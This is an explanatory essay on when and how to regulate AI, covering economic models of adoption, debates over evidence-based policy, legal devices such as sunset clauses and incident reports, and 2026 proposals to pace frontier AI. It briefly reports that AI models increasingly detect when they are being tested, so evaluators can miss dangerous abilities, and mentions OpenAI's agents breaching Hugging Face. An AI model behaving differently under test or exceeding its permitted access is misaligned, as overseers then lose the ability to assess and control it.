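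In their example, the new technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60 years.

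That difference depends heavily on how long the growth lasts. The model discounts future gains and losses by 4% a year, so a loss that grows forever at rate g is worth the first year's loss divided by 4% − g. This is 71 times the first year's loss if g is 2.6%, but 500 times if g is 3.8%. If growth fell back to 2% after 20 years, the multiples would be about 55 and 68. A government that doubts the growth will last forever therefore has much less reason to slow the faster technology.

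The case for some regulation is stronger. Companies bear only part of the damage they cause, so in the model they adopt the technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, because the most harmful uses can be profitable. A separate tax for each sector would correct both errors, but regulators would need to know a lot about the damage in each. A single tax on every sector would slow adoption without changing the order, but regulators could change the order by temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors.

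### Learning from use

The conclusion that society should wait and learn depends on how it learns. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that regulators discover harm only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose an AI product would bring benefits of 10 a year for two years but, with probability p, would also cause damage of 40 a year. If the government could learn nothing, it should allow the product only when p is below 25%. If a year of full use reveals the truth, and the government can then withdraw the product, the expected value of allowing it is

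10 − 40p + (1 − p) × 10 = 20 − 50p

Allowing the product has a positive expected value over the two years if p, the probability that it is harmful, is below 40%. When p is 30%, the government expects to lose 2 in the first year but gain 7 in the second, because it will keep the product only if it is safe.

If the government can't withdraw the product, it can't act on what it learns from a year of full use, so it may do better to allow only some uses at first. Gans assumes that the chance of revealing any harm is proportional to the share of uses allowed, so allowing a third of them gives a one-in-three chance. In this example, a government that puts p at 20% should start with about two-thirds of the possible uses, and one that puts p at 27% should start with about 45%. If they couldn't learn from early use, the first would allow all uses and the second would allow none.

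The table gives the general results for how learning changes the best initial level of adoption. An optimist expects the benefits to exceed the damage, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How regulators learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Higher | Lower for optimists, higher or unchanged for pessimists |
| From laboratory tests or time alone | Unchanged | Lower for optimists, unchanged for pessimists |

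Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions correspond to the bottom right of the table. The part that fits AI depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, and finding out through use would be dangerous. In education, however, Gans notes that AI might make students less motivated by undermining their assessments, but might also give them more personal teaching. The overall effect depends on how students behave once all of them have a chatbot, and only experience in schools can show that.

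Gans also suggests funding alternatives to the dominant AI design, so that companies have something to switch to if that design proves harmful.

### Speed limits, trials and risk ceilings

Newer models lead to different conclusions. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In the model, a company decides how far to expand a technology and can't reverse the expansion. The company may gain more than society if the technology succeeds, or suffer less if it fails, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't.

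The regulator's best policy is to cap how much the technology can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows. The company may go slower. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, and that this is the only such policy the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

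The proof assumes that the regulator can change the cap as soon as it learns something. An agency with the right powers might manage this, but a legislature that takes 20 months to pass a law could not. The model therefore leaves out much of the pacing problem.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, disagree with Acemoglu and Lensman about taxes. They argue that taxes on harm don't produce the best result because developers have different beliefs about the risks, and a regulator can't observe those beliefs. They propose instead that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use what it has learned to approve the AI system for public release or withdraw it.

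In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a government that promises to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe from AI development and how long development is delayed. In the paper's scenario, development would take 18 months at full speed, and the government allows at most 12 months' delay, or 30 months in all. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so the danger would have to be halved almost six times. Each halving takes about three months with all the company's computing devoted to safety, for a total of about 17 months.

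The government can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, since 17.2 months is 57% of 30. The true minimum is higher because the company also needs computing to develop the model. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government that makes both promises can't know whether it can keep them.

Gan also identifies a way that rapid progress makes delay less burdensome. In the model, the company's computing quadruples every year. If it spends the first year on safety, it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing instead of half, leaving the rest for customers or more safety research. A rival that didn't pause would also benefit from growth in computing, but the model includes no rival, only the limit on delay.

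In one version of this plan, the company devotes all its spare computing to safety. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for both of the plan's promises to hold, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of when to regulate the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence of its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations and so doesn't say which error is worse.

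Governments may learn less by waiting than the simple economic models suggest. AI companies keep much of the relevant information private. AI models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. Waiting has no option value if nobody is collecting the evidence or the tests can't find it.

Evidence about AI also ages quickly. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers research published before December 2025. After the first edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an interim update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, because one edition a year could not keep up.

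Some politicians, investors and researchers respond to this uncertainty by calling for "evidence-based AI policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds beyond those of other computer systems. Seventeen authors, most of them academics, argued in an article that policies involving a strong commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. The concern is reasonable, since a costly rule does more harm than good if the harm it is meant to prevent never appears.

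Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Researchers find it easier to study harms they can measure in a laboratory, and companies choose what to disclose. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine flights safely 39% of the time, so nine successes were weak evidence of safety. This is a problem for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that every year without a disaster is evidence that a technology is safe. The problem is worse for AI, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

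The critics also compare some calls for more evidence to the way the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They object that the article didn't disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between rules that limit what developers may do and rules about how they work. The second kind includes duties to register powerful models, assess their risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Weak evidence may justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty sooner, because the reports provide evidence.

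The earlier example shows how much this could be worth. Suppose a reporting duty costs 1 and reveals any harm soon enough for a full rule to prevent 50 of it. The expected net benefit is

p × (50 − 10) − 1 = 40p − 1

Requiring reports is better than waiting when p is above about 3%, and better than an immediate full rule when p is below 45%. It is therefore the best choice over a wide range of probabilities, provided the reports reveal the harm early. If they don't, the requirement only adds a cost. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of unnecessary paperwork negligible compared with the risks of AI, but they don't measure that burden.

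The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The 17 authors also called for a register of models, testing and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues complain that the proposal didn't say what regulators should do about these. The disagreement over expensive restrictions to prevent harms that nobody has yet seen is harder to resolve.

### Which numbers come from measurement

Few of the numbers in these models do.

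| Quantity | Value used | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with the old technology (Acemoglu and Lensman) | 2% a year | Measured growth of rich economies |
| Discount rate (Acemoglu and Lensman) | 4% a year | Chosen to give a 4% risk-free interest rate |
| Extra growth from the new technology (Acemoglu and Lensman) | 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year | A forecast for the United States |
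| Chance that the technology is disastrous (Acemoglu and Lensman) | 20% | Twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts |
| Size, timing and irreversibility of the disaster (Acemoglu and Lensman) | One to five times output, 20 years, half of sectors | Assumptions |
| Growth of computing (Gan) | Doubling every 6 months | Close to the measured trend in training |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed (Gan) | 75% | The judgement of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts |
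| Productivity of safety research (Gan) | Danger halves about every 3 months at full effort | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements |

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that matter in their model. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gans proves results without estimating any values for AI, as do Koh and Sanguanmoo. Their models can therefore show which policy suits which conditions, but not the date when a government should regulate.

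Researchers could measure some of the missing quantities for past technologies by recording when each came into use, when the first good evidence of harm appeared and how much harm the eventual rule prevented. These figures would replace the invented 60 and 20 in the simple example. Past cases can't be used to measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a government deciding whether to act on that risk has to rely on judgement.

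## Attempts to speed up rules or slow down technology

If technology outruns the law, a government can slow the technology or make the law more adaptable. Gary Marchant discussed both remedies in 2011, but concentrated on adapting the law because he didn't think slowing technology was realistic. Srivathsan Karanai Margan, writing in the actuaries' magazine *Contingencies* in 2025, offered the same choice and thought controlling the pace of innovation was becoming "nearly impossible". In 2026, however, people who build AI began asking governments to help slow it down.

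Officials have to notice a problem, decide to act, write a rule and enforce it, and delays can occur at any of these four stages. Speeding up one stage may not speed up the others. In April 2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, drafted a bipartisan bill to require safety tests for AI models. Five months later it was still stalled, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), and the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee expected no vote on AI legislation until the following year. The delay was in deciding to act, since a bill had already been drafted.

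| Device | Delay it shortens | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Deciding | Long record of forcing votes, many of them simple renewals |
| Scheduled review | Deciding | US copyright exemptions since 2000, regular but slow |
| Agency power to update limits | Deciding and writing | US export limits, updated within months or a year |
| Regulatory sandbox | Noticing | Good for firms' funding, thin for better rules |
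| Incident reports | Noticing | A small benefit for data breaches, too new to judge for AI |
| Deadline with a default rule | Deciding and writing | One good precedent, in hazardous waste; only a proposal for AI |
| Informal guidance | Writing | Widely used, seldom enforced |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Noticing and enforcing | Just begun at Anthropic |
| Waiting period for new AI models | None, but it gives officials more time | A proposal, with a short voluntary trial |

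### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

An old rule normally stays in force if the legislature does nothing, but a sunset clause ends it on a set date unless legislators renew it. If the 1986 email law had contained a sunset clause, the senators who blocked reform would have needed a majority to keep the 180-day rule.

American states have the longest experience with sunset laws. Colorado passed the first general one, for state agencies, in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. By 1990 around a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and seldom led to the closure of an important agency. Texas kept its system and has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies.

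Congress tends to renew laws that are set to expire. In 2001 it set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. A useful law can also expire by accident. A 2015 act protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress couldn't agree on the funding bill that would have extended it.

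A scheduled review keeps the law in place but makes officials reconsider part of it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans people from breaking the digital locks on films, software and devices. Congress knew the ban might block legitimate uses it couldn't predict, so every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grants temporary exemptions. A 2006 exemption allowed people to unlock their phones to switch networks. In 2012 the Librarian refused to renew it for newly bought phones, and Congress restored it in 2014 after more than 100,000 people signed a petition.

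The reviews are dependable but slow. In the latest round, people had to propose new exemptions by August 2023 and got a decision in October 2024, 14 months later. If problems arise evenly over the three-year cycle, the average wait for the next round of proposals adds 18 months, for a total of 32 months, compared with about 20 months for the average EU law.

The statute behind a review also limits what the review can fix. In the same round, researchers asked for permission to bypass locks on generative AI models so they could test the models for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office advised against it, mainly because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' terms of use and account bans, which a copyright exemption would not remove.

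### Powers to update a rule

An agency that can change a technical limit itself doesn't have to wait for the legislature. US officials used this power to restrict Nvidia's A800 chip, though it still took them about a year.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission similar powers over the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses. Once the Commission adopts a change, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The Commission must also consider every year whether the lists of high-risk and banned uses need amending, and report on the whole Act every four years from 2029. The Commission's update powers last five years but renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so the time limit is much weaker than an ordinary sunset clause.

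California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, goes less far. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's main definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

Powers to update rules help only if someone notices that a rule needs changing. Parekh reports that the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and that the Commission appointed its scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026, almost two years after the Act came into force. The powers also don't extend to activities that the Act leaves out, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. It was therefore unclear whether the Act applied when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

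### Sandboxes and incident reports

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016. In the first year it received 146 applications and accepted 50.

The economists Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and two colleagues compared firms that had already joined the sandbox with similar firms that had not, which was possible because firms entered in batches. Joining increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about 50%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The economists attribute this partly to investors knowing more about a supervised firm.

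The funding data are good evidence that sandboxes help firms, but they can't show whether the regulator wrote better rules, or wrote them sooner, because of what it saw. A government trying to keep up with technology needs to know that. A trial with a few hundred customers may also miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a product.

The AI Act requires every EU country to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. A company that follows its agreed plan in good faith can't be fined under the Act for what happens there, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

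Incident reports are a simpler way to learn about problems, and they feature in the main AI laws:

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
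| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The Paypers' 2026 article *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine for a first violation of the New York law at $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's 2026 analysis *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits should speed up enforcement, because a regulator would not have to discover that a company had ignored its own safety plan.

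It is too early to know whether these duties make AI safer. The closest evidence comes from state laws that made companies tell customers about stolen data. Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues estimated in 2011 that these laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. That benefit is modest, and those laws warned victims directly, whereas the AI laws mainly inform officials. The deadlines in California and New York also start only when the company learns of an incident, so they don't apply to incidents it has missed.

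### Deadlines with a default rule

Legislatures often give agencies deadlines, and agencies often miss them. A 1985 study found that the EPA had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set it. Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador, wants Congress to penalize delay. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), she proposes an expert AI agency with specific duties, firm deadlines, and default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline.

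Kornbluh cites hazardous waste as a precedent, and the record there is encouraging. In 1984 Congress banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste unless the EPA had set treatment standards for it. The ban took effect in stages ending in May 1990. With a complete ban approaching, the agency issued its main sets of standards on or close to schedule. For some wastes, Congress had set a milder default in the early stages, and the EPA put off many of those until the final deadline.

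The threat worked partly because a ban would have hurt industry more than any likely standard, so companies that would normally have tried to delay a rule had a reason to want this one finished. An AI law that banned the training of more powerful models until safety standards existed would give developers the same reason. If the law only required them to publish a safety plan until then, they might prefer the agency to be late.

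Legislators have to write the default, which sets what happens if an agency misses its deadline, before they know what the agency will learn. Kornbluh praises a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give agencies six months to publish standards for different levels of AI hazard. OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, spent an average of 54 months preparing each standard before proposing it. With a deadline as short as six months, the default may well take effect, so Congress should choose one it would accept.

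### Guidance instead of law

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, thinks the pacing problem has an advantage. He argued in The Bridge (2018) that supporters of innovation may see it as "more like the pacing benefit", because outdated rules have less power to hold back useful inventions. He favours permission by default, under which people can launch a product without asking first and the government steps in if there is good evidence of serious harm.

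Thierer gave several reasons why regulators can't keep up. Inventors combine cheap chips, sensors and networks in ever more ways. The public quickly comes to expect new products and resists losing them. Old rules accumulate until governments can hardly change them, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. He still wanted some oversight through "soft law", which includes agency guidance, industry standards and codes of practice. Officials can write these in months because they don't need a vote.

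One of Thierer's examples is weak. He argued that the market made the US government's case against Microsoft moot while it dragged on, because Firefox and Chrome became serious competitors. But the government agreed to settle in November 2001, three years before the first full version of Firefox and almost seven before Chrome, so neither browser can explain why it settled for less than a break-up.

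Marchant reached a similar view about AI. ASU College of Law's *Professor Gary Marchant on Why Soft Law is the Best Approach* summarises his position as being that soft law has its challenges, but hard law has too many limitations for such a fast-moving technology. His own evidence shows the challenges are serious. His *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, written for Carnegie Council, draws on a review that tested programmes from around the world against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to make sure they kept their promises.

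The more effective programmes had indirect enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy. In stem-cell research, for example, funders and journals can require scientists to follow the field's guidelines, so a scientist who ignores them may lose a grant or a publication. Large AI companies have their own money and don't need journals, so it is less clear who could enforce guidelines on them.

Kornbluh argues that AI companies have already had their chance, citing a series of promises from the 2024 Seoul summit to the "morally binding" White House accord of September 2026. Thierer answers that the pacing problem makes complaints about lax soft law increasingly irrelevant. That doesn't follow, because guidance may be the best rule available for a while if legislation is too slow, but it won't bind a company that decides to ignore it.

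### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

Scientists have sometimes slowed a technology. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some kinds of genetic engineering, and researchers largely observed it until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions in February 1975. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public money. A 2023 open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, but no such pause followed.

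In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They feared that AI would soon automate much of AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they didn't ask for an immediate one. In economic terms, they wanted option value, the benefit of being able to slow down later if necessary.

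Officials can already restrict access to AI models within days or weeks under existing law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. But a company may still be able to use a delayed model internally to build a better one, which was the signatories' main concern.

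They also said that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each get 6 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each company gains 3 by racing, whatever its rival does, but both get less if both race than if both slow down.

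A fine deters racing only if the expected fine is more than 3. If the fine is 4, inspectors have to catch more than three-quarters of violations, but if it is 12, catching more than a quarter is enough. Heavy penalties can therefore partly make up for imperfect inspection.

In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work.

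Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law to achieve this. He still considers a general pause both infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises most of the plan's provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally.
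- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
- A much stronger model would have to wait before it could help build the next one.
- An agency would stop models that passed set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

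Amodei had also considered a cap on the computing that companies use for research, but he now prefers capability limits because they reward a company for making its models safer. They would also avoid the main flaw of compute thresholds, which miss capable models that need little computing to train. However, capability limits depend on tests, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

### How much time a waiting period would gain

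VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Its effect depends on how much faster research goes with the new model's help. If the wait is w days and the new model makes research s times as fast, the company spends w days on work that would otherwise have taken w/s. The delay to the next model is therefore

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

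provided that the company can't finish the next model during the wait.

An outside assessment found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If each new model also doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay the next model by 45 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 30. The 45-day delays would add up to a year after about eight generations of models. If a new model made research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait would delay the next one by 81 days. The rule would therefore have the most effect if AI research accelerated sharply, which Amodei wants to prevent.

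A wait of two or three months is far too short for a legislature to write a law, but it could be long enough for evaluators to test a model and for an agency with existing powers to block it.

Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which under the same assumption would delay the next model by only a week. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shortfall from the 60 to 90 days to investor pressure to keep releasing models. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Parekh notes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Companies can evidently slow down a little on their own, but these pauses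 are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make the difference.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. If tests and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

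The plan addresses Sacks's objection by covering only companies at or near the frontier, which exempts most start-ups. New York's law similarly applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. The plan's exemption leaves those models uncovered, and extending the rules to them would strengthen Sacks's objection.

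Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to official approval, and that he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Amodei replies that liability is necessary but not enough, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The reply is persuasive for the worst harms, because a court normally orders compensation after the damage, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company that caused it.

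Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the plan for nearly the opposite reason. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the pace is ahead of its competitors. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection by putting a government agency in charge. OpenAI called for shared limits on superintelligence the same day but, as Parekh notes, did not say who would enforce them.

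### Competition with China and verification

Opponents also argue, and not only about AI, that an American slowdown would let other countries catch up. In *We Must Take Deceleration Seriously*, Healey complains that when anyone even hints at slowing the overall pace of innovation, the usual reply is that others will get ahead of America. President Trump has said that regulation would cede ground to China, and in September he told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

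Amodei replies that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back with tighter controls on chips. But he also says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). A six-week delay fits easily within that lead, but the extra year or two could use up all of it unless export controls or an agreement also slowed China. Amodei's plan includes talks with China, and the two governments have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

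Any agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Within the United States, Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The evaluators could check records of which models a company uses for research, but some cases would be unclear. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait still allows safety work, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable.

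Checking compliance abroad is harder. An American evaluator has no right to enter a Chinese company, and few Americans would want Chinese evaluators to have an employee's access to Anthropic. The two countries might instead monitor what is visible from outside, such as large data centres and their electricity use. That could reveal a big training project, but it would not show whether a company had used its newest model to help develop the next one.
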